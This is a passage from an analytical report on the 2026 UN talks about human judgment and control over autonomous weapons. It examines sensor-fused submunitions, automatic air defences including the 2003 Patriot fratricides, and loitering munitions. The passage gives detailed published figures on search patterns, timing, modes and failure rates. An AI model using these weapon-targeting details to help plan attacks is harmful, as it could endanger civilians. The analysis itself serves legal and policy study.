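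Other governments had taken similar positions. The United States said that control and human judgment have no status in customary law, and Australia regarded them as a means of complying with IHL rather than a separate obligation. Even some states that were happier with the text did not claim that it created new law. France reminded the group that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal said that the group was neither codifying nor developing international law. The text therefore did not make any previously lawful weapon unlawful. It could matter later if states turn it into a binding instrument or if armed forces begin to follow it voluntarily.

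The GGE recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse the agreed elements and decide how the work should continue. Austria argued beforehand that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. It led the push for a binding protocol together with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

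That was not enough under the consensus rule. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the "watered-down agreement" to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The GGE will work on an instrument until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots complained that it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The September report left the results of future discussions open, so governments can revisit the word order, the status of the measures and Ireland's proposal when the group meets again.

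## Sensor-fused submunitions: a few seconds of autonomy and no recall

A sensor-fused submunition is a small warhead that searches the ground as it falls and fires at an object matching its target profile. Engineers developed these weapons so that artillery and aircraft could destroy tanks without hitting each one with a whole shell or bomb. Nobody approves the vehicle the warhead strikes or can stop the warhead after release. But a person chooses when to use it and which small area it searches, and the search lasts only a few seconds.

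### How the warheads find a target

The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS are artillery shells that each carry two submunitions. BONUS works in five steps, as Unterseher describes in *Army Programs* and BAE Systems in *155mm BONUS* (2017):

1. Activation: the gun crew sets a time fuze, aims and fires. The shell can travel up to 35 km.
2. Release: over the target area, the shell ejects its submunitions, which slow down and steady themselves on small fixed wings.
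3. Search: at a height of 175 metres, each submunition starts looking for targets. It falls at 45 metres per second and spins 15 times per second, with its sensors pointing 30 degrees away from the axis of spin.
4. Match: software combines infrared readings with a laser profile of the object to separate combat vehicles from false targets.
5. Strike: on a match, the warhead fires a slug of metal into the vehicle's roof at more than two kilometres per second. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself.

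Falling 175 metres at that speed takes just under four seconds. At the start, the sensors look at a point about 100 metres from the spot directly below, so they can cover a circle 200 metres across, or 32,000 square metres. With each turn the submunition drops three metres and the circle's radius shrinks by about 1.7 metres. The sensors therefore trace a tightening spiral whose lines are too close together for a tank to fit between them. Gerhardsson (2002) adds in *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* that the warhead fires immediately on detection. It will therefore tend to hit a vehicle near the edge of the circle rather than one in the middle, and it cannot pass over a minor target and wait for a more important one.

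SMArt 155 descends by parachute. It starts searching at about 150 metres and scans about 35,000 square metres, according to *Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions* (Wich 2008), a presentation by one of its makers. It uses infrared, radar and a radiometer, which measures the natural radiation that objects give off. It also fires on the first pass. It probably searches for longer than BONUS because it descends more slowly, but still only for seconds.

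The American CBU-105 bomb carries ten canisters, each holding four warheads called Skeets, for a total of forty. The canisters come down by parachute, and near the ground a small rocket motor spins each one and throws its Skeets outwards. Each Skeet scans with infrared and laser sensors and fires at a vehicle that matches its target profile. If it finds none, it should destroy itself after about eight seconds. The bomb's manufacturer, Textron, advertised coverage of up to 30 acres per bomb, almost four times the area that one BONUS submunition searches.

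People are without control for longer than the submunitions spend searching. A shell can take more than a minute to reach a distant target, and the crew cannot control it in flight. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 500 metres in one minute, enough to leave a 200-metre circle.

### Judgment, involvement and control

These weapons fit the American standard comfortably. An officer decides that the armoured vehicles in a certain place are worth attacking, that the risk to anyone nearby is acceptable, and how many shells to fire. The search ends within seconds, so the commander can easily keep it within the intended time and area. The Pentagon's directive excludes unguided munitions, and one could argue that BONUS is unguided because its submunitions cannot steer. The US Army was buying more of the shells in 2020, according to BAE Systems' *U.S. Army purchases additional 155mm BONUS munitions*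 (2020). The Senate committee's 2026 draft, if it applied to these weapons, would be harder to satisfy because it calls for human supervision and some way to intervene or terminate. A self-destruct timer terminates the search without a person operating it.

The British standard also permits sensor-fused submunitions. The gun crew sets the aim point and the fuze, and the Ministry of Defence accepts setting a weapon's operating parameters as a form of human involvement.

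Whether these weapons meet a "human control" standard depends on which of its three readings applies. If a person must approve each vehicle, or must watch the warhead and be able to stop it, the weapons fail everywhere, even over an empty desert. If users only have to anticipate and limit the effects, the answer depends on what is inside the search circle and how well they know the weapon.

Gerhardsson reports a test that gives some idea of what a BONUS user could anticipate. Engineers released 25 submunitions with targets inside their search areas. Nineteen detected a target and 16 hit one, while three gave false alarms and three destroyed themselves on reaching the ground. The false-alarm rate was 12%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A computer model had predicted four false alarms and 14 hits for the same conditions, so the makers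 could forecast roughly how many submunitions would give false alarms, though not which ones. A false alarm on a test range probably just fires a slug of metal into the soil, but beside a village the slug could hit a bus.

The figures come from a manufacturer and describe an early version of the shell. Later versions also have the laser profile sensor. An American counterpart, SADARM, did worse in 1996, with eight hits from 18 submunitions in tests the US Army ran to confirm that it had fixed a problem with collisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

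The small search area can also make an attack seem smaller than it is. In the simulated desert attacks that Gerhardsson presents, an even chance of destroying 30% of the targets required six to twelve shells. A commander who fires ten shells releases twenty warheads, each of which matches targets independently.

*Target profiles* (Article 36, 2020) argues that operators understand what a weapon can do on the basis of its target profile. A profile that covers only tanks and similar vehicles fits the ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature. But Wich also promoted SMArt's warhead for use against lightly armoured vehicles and thin steel, and proposed a rocket version with software that soldiers could load at the launcher. If an army widened the profile to include those targets, a gunner would need to know much more about local traffic to anticipate the effects of the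 same four-second search.

### The point of no return

According to the United Nations transcript, Finland's delegate opposed Ireland's proposal on keeping human judgment effective in September 2026 by arguing that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack. The delegate added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can still abort it.

The first half of the argument is a serious problem for any rule that requires humans to be able to intervene until the strike. No one can recall a BONUS shell after the gun fires, and the same is true of an ordinary shell. Allowing a short final period without human control would not help, because any period long enough for an ordinary shell's flight would also cover most of a BONUS shell's flight. The two fly in much the same way, and the BONUS search adds only seconds.

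But Finland's argument doesn't account for how much is still undecided at the point of no return. When a gunner fires an ordinary shell, where it will land is more or less settled. Firing BONUS settles the area but not which vehicle will be hit. A drone without a radio link can't be recalled after launch, and may then search for hours. So the argument shows that the lack of a recall mechanism cannot be enough to condemn a weapon, but it doesn't show that a weapon may keep choosing targets for any length of time after the point of no return.

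Norway reads the Irish proposal as requiring that people be able to act when the law requires a new judgment. That reading would probably allow BONUS, because a flight of about a minute leaves little time for the need to arise. An observer might still see a bus drive into the circle while the shell is in the air, and nobody could stop the attack. The same risk is lawful with ordinary shells if the attackers took feasible precautions before firing.

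The second half of Finland's argument is much weaker for these weapons. A BONUS submunition can hold its fire if nothing matches, but its makers describe no sensor or software for noticing civilians beside a tank. It therefore cannot abort to spare them, which is the most important reason to abort under IHL. Once the warhead fires, the slug reaches the ground in less than a tenth of a second. The self-destruct mechanism meets the ICRC's fallback for weapons that nobody can feasibly stop, but it mainly protects people from unexploded warheads after the attack and does not protect anyone standing next to the vehicle that the warhead hits.

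### A tank column or a suspected area

A BONUS submunition has the capabilities that the September text describes, including engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" (final wording, quoted in EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Whether the text covers a particular attack therefore depends on its exclusion for a "specific group of targets" that people have determined themselves.

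Suppose an observer sees six enemy tanks on a road and a battery fires BONUS at them. This is almost exactly Norway's example of a convoy on a particular road, so the shell should fall outside the category. Aurel Sari's Lieber Institute essay supports treating this case differently, because when a person preselects the target, the duty to verify it can be fully met before launch.

Suppose instead that the army has only a report that there may be tanks in a wood, and the battery fires the same shell at the wood. People have chosen a class of object, and the warhead will determine which member to strike, if there is one. The shell then falls within the category. The chair had suggested adding the word "specific" to the exclusion only in August, and a delegation told the meeting on August 31 that the word might make the text more precise, according to the United Nations transcript.

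Many real attacks would fall between these cases. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *SMArt 155* (2017) recommends the shell for targets with "large target location errors", meaning the army does not know exactly where they are. An observer may have identified a particular column and then lost sight of it behind a hill. Under the chair's explanation, the column probably still counts as a specific group, because that depends on who determined the group and does not require anyone to know its exact position.

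The submunition cannot recognise the column that the observer saw, and only the aim and timing connect the two. If the column has driven on and a peacekeepers' armoured vehicle has entered the circle, the warhead may fire at that instead. The exclusion still seems to apply, because people did determine a group. The attack must comply with IHL, but the measures that the September text recommends for autonomous weapons would not apply to it. This gap is fairly small when a shell arrives within a minute or two, but it would be larger for a weapon that took an hour to reach the same column.

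In his EJIL: Talk! article, Sari also questions where the weapon system ends. The agreed wording covers components "operating together", and he thinks it might include sensors that only feed information into an attack. For BONUS, the system could then include the drone that spots the tanks and the computer that passes their position to the gun. A state might therefore have to include both in a legal review, even though the submunition can find and strike a vehicle without them.

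### The cluster munitions exception

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions deals with some of the same weapons without mentioning judgment, control or involvement. It bans its member states from using, making, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions. Its definition excludes munitions that have all five features the drafters required to prevent indiscriminate effects over wide areas and danger from unexploded submunitions.

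| Required feature | SMArt 155 | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes: two | No: ten canisters or forty Skeets |
| Each weighs more than four kilograms | Almost certainly | Canisters yes, Skeets no |
| Each detects and engages a single target object | Yes | Skeets yes, canisters no |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes, on each Skeet |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes, through its battery | Yes, on each Skeet |

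It is unclear at first whether the CBU-105's submunitions are its canisters or its Skeets, but the bomb fails the test either way, however well its sensors work. It carries ten canisters, when the limit is fewer than ten, and each canister engages up to four targets instead of one. The forty Skeets also exceed the limit, and each one is too light.

SMArt 155 passes the first test easily. Its makers publish the weight of the whole shell, 47 kg, more readily than the weight of each submunition. But the shell has a thin wall and contains over four kilograms of explosive, so its two warheads, with their metal liners, sensors and casings, must each weigh well over four kilograms. ArmsNet lists the weight of a BONUS submunition, which also has a self-destruct mechanism, as 6.5 kg.

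Under the fifth feature, an essential component, such as a battery, must run out irreversibly and leave the weapon unable to work. Wich writes that battery burn-out triggers SMArt's self-destruction. If that fails, the dead battery should still leave the warhead unable to search or fire. Germany is a party to the convention and evidently considers the shell lawful. In *New serial production of SMArt 155 slated for 2024*, Foss reported plans to make a significant number of the shells for the German Army by 2027.

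People have nearly the same role in using a CBU-105 Skeet and a SMArt submunition. A person chooses the place and the time, and the warhead chooses the vehicle. No reading of "judgment", "control" or "involvement" obviously separates the two, although the bomb covers a larger area, which makes its effects harder to anticipate. The convention separates them by the number and weight of their submunitions, which an inspector can check without knowing how an army intends to use the weapon. The rule is crude, though. It counts submunitions per munition, so a battery that fires ten SMArt shells can lawfully release twenty warheads over one target, while a bomb that released ten at once would break the treaty. The convention also does not limit where a gunner may fire SMArt, so an attack on a crowded town would have to be judged under the ordinary rules of IHL.

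The United States, which has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, first used the CBU-105 in combat in April 2003, when a B-52 bomber dropped six of them on an Iraqi tank column in Iraq. That attack would probably fall outside the September 2026 category because the crew was attacking a particular column. The convention would have barred a party from using these bombs, which released 240 warheads in total.

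The best-documented failures come from Yemen. In 2015, Human Rights Watch investigated attacks by the Saudi-led coalition and found canisters with Skeets still attached, as well as Skeets that had separated but not exploded. Their self-destruct mechanisms had not worked as advertised. US export rules allowed no more than 1% of the submunitions to remain unexploded. The finds cast doubt on whether the weapon met that limit, but they don't give a reliable failure rate, because investigators could not count all the Skeets that had worked.

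Ukraine has more recently used SMArt 155 against Russian vehicles, as The Armourer's Bench describes in *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*. Videos of successful strikes are poor evidence of reliability, since soldiers have little reason to publish videos of misses.

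## Automatic air defence: supervision when there are only seconds to act

Automatic air defences shoot down missiles, aircraft and drones that approach a ship or a base. Unlike a BONUS shell, they have operators who can watch them and switch them off. An operator may sit at the console all night but may have only seconds to deal with any one missile.

### Three systems and their modes

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can by itself search for, evaluate, track and fire at targets, then assess whether it has destroyed them. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of firing. A navy training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, describes an automatic and a manual mode for use against air targets. In manual mode, the crew decides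 whether to fire.

Aegis is the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Operators manage Aegis with "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions, according to *Fire Control Systems*, another training text. A crew could write a statement that applies only to objects flying low and fast towards the ship from one direction.

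Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies an object partly by its flight path and partly by identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer with a code.

Aegis and Patriot have similar levels of automation, which CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, compares:

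| Level | Aegis | Patriot | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual | Manual | Labels each radar track friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Separate settings for IFF queries, labels and removal of false tracks | One automatic mode | Works with the labels the software assigns |
| Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode | Orders each launch |
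| Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" | Automatic mode | Can halt an engagement |

The last two levels differ in that, if the operator does nothing, the interceptor launches in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, adds that a Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on army air defence for more than 35 years. His main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where many more aircraft could be mistaken for missiles.

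### How long a veto lasts

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in 50 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 17. The operator cannot use all of that time. Assume, for illustration, that the software needs six seconds to track and classify the missile, the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and it must hit the missile at least 3 km from the ship.

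| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile is 3 km away | 40 s | 13.3 s |
| Tracking and classification | −6 s | −6 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −3 s | −3 s |
| Left for a human decision | 31 s | 4.3 s |

An operator with 31 seconds could look at the track, ask a colleague whether a friendly aircraft is due, and stop the launch, but one with four seconds could do little more than react to a symbol on the screen.

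Small changes in conditions can leave the operator with even less time, or none. Weather and clutter affect the distance at which an Aegis radar establishes a track, according to the naval affairs site CIMSEC. If the ship detected a missile at 10 km, the operator would have about 14 seconds for the slower missile and none for the faster one. If it detected four of the slower missiles together at 15 km, the operator would have less than eight seconds for each.

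The table also applies only if the system waits until the last possible moment to launch. In automatic mode it could launch as soon as it had classified the missile. The operator could then abort only while the interceptor was in flight, about ten seconds for the slower missile and five for the faster one, and could not abort a burst from a gun at all.

Patriot crews sometimes have longer. In the 2003 Iraq war, they had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage short-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association.

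### The Patriot attacks of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading directly for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the track using identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

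The crew had about a minute to decide and few ways to check the aircraft's identity. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not query the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used because it had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

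The crew would have done best to wait. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The classification criteria were also very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq.

US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably sufficient to cause the loss. That goes too far, since the British inquiry found that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. But the broad classification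 criteria did make the IFF failure far more dangerous than it should have been.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Hawley writes that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, the system showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

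Accounts differ on what the officer meant. Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, states that the command centre had to launch an interceptor quickly. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Asking more people did not help because a false track had misled them all.

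An army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. If he is right about the order, a person took the last action before the launch without intending to attack anything.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With up to 60 Patriot units watching, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million error rate could be expected to produce several mistakes. The board found the largely automatic operating procedure poorly suited to these conditions and called for more operator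 oversight and control.

### Why operators trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The army had encouraged this reliance. According to CSET, official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. CSET also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic rather than automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

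A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works and stepping in at the right moment. They lose track of the situation, and with little practice they also lose the skill to take over. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

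Better software may make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found more automation bias when systems were consistently accurate than when their accuracy varied. The paper's own experiment, which had a more encouraging result, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, which may reflect their training. But the cadets were taking a survey of about 12 minutes and were not in combat, so the result is weak evidence about how a crew would act at the end of a long watch.

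Operators can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Requiring a person to approve each launch would not have prevented that attack.

The power to stop an attack also doesn't help if nobody uses it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's friend-or-foe identification system and data link had been unreliable for weeks and that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch gave no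 order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators blamed poor training, failed equipment and low awareness of the situation, so the incident is better evidence about human supervision than about automatic firing.

Some of these failures begin long before an operator uses the system. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes accidents such as those involving Vincennes and Patriot to a disconnect between the developers and users of military software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system so long without a restart. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concludes that certification should examine such design choices before the government awards a contract, because the conditions for human oversight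 are largely set once a system is fielded.

### Singapore's objection and Norway's reply

Singapore used air defence as its example against Ireland's proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate doubted that a person with only seconds to act would have the "cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully", according to the United Nations transcript.

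The calculation above supports this objection for the faster missile. Singapore's other objection, that constant human control contradicts autonomy, is weaker. A system that fires unless a person vetoes it still selects and attacks targets without further human action, so it is autonomous under the usual definition.

Norway replied that people need this capacity only when the law requires a judgment. Much then depends on what counts as the system's "operation". Singapore was describing one engagement, which may last 17 seconds. But a ship may leave Aegis in automatic mode all night, while friendly jets return, an airline resumes flights or the IFF fails. Each of these changes could require a new judgment about whether automatic mode is still lawful, and the crew would usually have minutes to narrow a doctrine statement or switch to semi-automatic. The crew can keep that capacity throughout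 the night.

A harder case is an airliner that turns towards the ship in the last few seconds of a fast missile's approach, when nobody has time to respond to the change. Norway's reply works only if the law does not require a new judgment in those seconds. That is plausible, since the duty to take precautions covers only feasible ones, but Norway's wording does not make it explicit. Singapore's concern would be easier to meet if the text required that people be able to change or end automatic operation between engagements, and during an engagement where feasible.

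### Which modes the standards would allow

A human control standard that requires a person to approve each target would bar automatic mode even on an empty ocean, but would allow Aegis and Patriot in semi-automatic mode and Phalanx in manual mode. The US military came close to trying such a standard after the F/A-18 incident, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation for each engagement. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorisation, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of use. The rule was never tested, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley accepts that automatic operation is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who had to approve each launch.

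If "control" means supervision, what it permits depends on whether the crew must supervise each engagement or the watch as a whole. Requiring a real veto in every engagement would allow automatic fire at the slower missile but forbid it at the faster one, where the ship needs it most. Requiring supervision only over the whole watch would allow automatic fire at both, provided the crew could change the mode in time.

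Control over effects gives the most sensible result because what it requires depends on what else is in the sky. An airliner cruises at roughly 250 metres per second. The slower missile in the example is not much faster, and the operator has 31 seconds to tell them apart. The faster missile, which leaves no time for a person to act, flies more than three times as fast as an airliner, so it is much harder to mistake for one. Near civil air traffic, a crew could therefore reserve automatic mode for very fast objects and approve all other launches themselves. Aegis's doctrine statements seem well suited to such a rule, while Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode was not. But a speed threshold would not protect against a false track like the one that led to White's death, so the crew would also need evidence that the system rarely produces false tracks.

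The 2003 victims were friendly aircrew, so these attacks were not failures to distinguish civilians from combatants, but a similar misclassification could kill the passengers of an airliner with a broken transponder. Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* examines 28 air defence systems, the destruction of three airliners and the two Patriot attacks. Bode's 2021 summary of the same title argues that decades of automation in air defence have gradually diminished meaningful human control. This is a good reason not to treat every existing practice as acceptable, although some of the failures above happened when people had plenty of control and used it badly.

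The American judgment standard permits automatic mode, and the Pentagon's directive even exempts some supervised local defences from senior review. The standard would not bar Patriot because of the Tornado shootdown, but it would raise the question of whether anyone had exercised appropriate judgment in choosing such broad criteria for the skies over Kuwait. The order to bring the launchers to ready would be a clearer failure, because the 2023 directive requires clear feedback on a weapon's status and clear procedures for activating it.

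The British involvement standard also allows automatic mode, since the crew sets the parameters. Watts told Parliament that the defence ministry had described the Royal Navy's Phalanx as "automated" in its withdrawn 2017 doctrine. The crew's involvement could become nominal, however. Hawley describes a similar problem with "positive human control", which American rules had required of air defences for roughly 20 years without clearly defining it. Officials would say that a system met the requirement even if that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The requirement had little effect on how the army designed or used Patriot.

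Heather Roff, who helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control, argues in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that the idea never meant physical control of each shot. She thinks it means the same as "appropriate human judgment", since both concern the rules and processes through which people authorise force. She says the original 2013 idea included adequate information about the context, a positive action by an operator, and accountability. The crew that shot down the Tornado took a positive action, and investigators could identify who had fired. But the crew lacked adequate information, and would have lacked it whether their orders had called for human judgment, control or involvement.

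### Drones and moving guns

The argument from speed does not always apply to drones. A long-range attack drone flying at 50 metres per second would need five minutes to cover 15 km. A small drone flying at 20 metres per second that radar detects only 1 km away would take 50 seconds to arrive. An operator could often approve fire at a single drone in that time. The case for automatic mode is stronger when dozens of drones arrive at once or arrive alongside missiles.

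Such mixed attacks also make friendly aircraft harder to protect. On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The announcement did not identify the weapon or its operating mode, so the incident shows how hard it is to identify friendly aircraft, but it is not evidence of a fault in automation.

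Phalanx is a defence against missiles, but its current version also has an electro-optical sensor for use against drones, helicopters and small, fast boats. Unlike a drone, a boat may carry fishermen, or sailors trying to surrender. A crew that can justify automatic fire at missiles therefore cannot assume that the same justification covers everything the gun can hit.

Putting an automatic gun on a truck would make it harder to set safe directions of fire. The crew of a ship or fixed base can track the traffic around it and mark out directions in which the gun must not fire, but on a road those directions change every few minutes. A gun firing at Phalanx's rate of 3,000 rounds a minute could miss a low-flying drone and send 50 rounds towards a village in one second. Things can also go wrong when a weapon moves faster than its support, as with the Tornado battery, which was ready to fire before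 its communications equipment had arrived.

A standard of control over effects would let a convoy use automatic mode in empty desert but require it to switch that mode off, or restrict it to safe directions, before entering a town. The American and British standards could support the same rule, because judgment and involvement that were appropriate in the desert may not be in the town. For a moving gun, the crew would have to make that decision again whenever the surroundings changed, or engineers would have to build the permitted firing directions into a map that the gun follows. With the map, no one would have to react within seconds, but it would protect people only where someone had marked their homes on it.

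## Loitering munitions: long searches over wide areas

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles over an area looking for targets, sometimes for hours, and destroys itself by diving onto one. Air-defence crews, by contrast, wait for targets to arrive. The argument from speed is much weaker for loitering munitions, because a drone that can circle for six hours can usually wait for a person to answer, provided the two can still communicate.

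### Who finds the target

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 models using brochures, press releases and news reports. The accompanying study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), found that at least 16 states had acquired them. The catalogue predates most of the drones now flying over Ukraine, so it is more useful as history than as a guide to current weapons.

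The Harpy, which hunts radars, is the oldest model in that history. Israel Aerospace Industries began developing it in the 1980s. It can fly for nine hours and has a range of 200 km. The company later developed a data link that lets a remote operator designate targets. If a newer version, the Harpy NG, cannot find the target its operator designated, it can attack a secondary target or ditch in an area chosen beforehand.

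The Israeli Harop and the American Switchblade carry cameras. An operator watches the video, picks the target and can call off the dive if, for example, a child walks into view. These weapons are not autonomous when soldiers use them this way. The camera can also show the operator a school beside a radar, while the Harpy's radio seeker can identify the radar quite well but cannot detect the school.

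Knowing the model of a loitering munition is not always enough to know how it finds its target. The Mini Harpy, for example, has both a sensor that detects radar signals and a camera. According to Watts and Bode's catalogue, it can attack a transmitting radar fully autonomously, or an operator can use the camera to guide it to a target that emits no signal.

Most manufacturers say that a person must authorise each strike, but some hint that their weapons could operate without one. Bode and Watts quote the head of Switchblade's manufacturer as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". They also found that 14 of the 24 models had target profiles for people and that manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. They argue that automation has already reduced the quality of human control over individual strikes. Their evidence for this is stronger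 about what companies design and sell than about how soldiers use the weapons, and they acknowledge that they do not know the rules armed forces apply to that use.

### When the link fails

Jamming easily defeats a drone that needs its pilot until impact, so developers have let software finish the attack. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and marks it, the software locks on to its image, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the link drops. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* (Smith) describes earlier systems of this kind, which needed a person to choose the target but could complete the strike under jamming. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that by September 2026 both Russia and Ukraine had deployed drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves.

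If the drone hits the vehicle that the pilot marked, it resembles a missile that locks on to a target its pilot chose. It satisfies a rule that a person must approve each target, but not a rule that a person must be able to stop the weapon until impact. The time when no one can stop it may be short, since a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers the last kilometre in 40 seconds.

The harder case is a drone that loses both its link to its pilot and its target, for example because the vehicle has driven behind a building. Engineers could program the drone to crash, to look for the same vehicle again, or to attack anything nearby that matches its target profile. If it is programmed to attack any match, it becomes an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, and the pilot's approval of a tank does not cover a lorry the drone hits instead. A legal review limited to the drone's normal mode would miss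 this.

China told the GGE in September that some small autonomous systems deactivate automatically when disconnected, according to the United Nations transcript. That is the safest response for civilians, but an army facing constant jamming would lose many drones that way.

Software can also weaken the approval itself. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI, one speaker says that a pilot may not see a target that the software has spotted from a kilometre away and marked with a square. A pilot who approves the square without waiting for a clearer picture is relying on the software's identification of the target. Waiting a few more seconds might give the pilot a clear enough view, unless the jamming begins first.

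### Reports of attacks without an operator

In a March 2021 report, a UN panel of experts appeared to say that a year earlier, during Libya's civil war, forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions. But as Bode and Watts point out, STM had previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes".

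In Libya, the software may have found the targets by itself, or an operator may have picked each one on video, possibly losing the link in the last few seconds. The wreckage would look much the same in every case. STM's statements do not settle the question, because the company had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy before the report and to deny it afterwards. The Kargu-2 case is therefore good evidence that STM was selling an autonomous mode, but poor evidence that anyone used it. Bode and Watts add that it is unclear whether any armed force has fielded even the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

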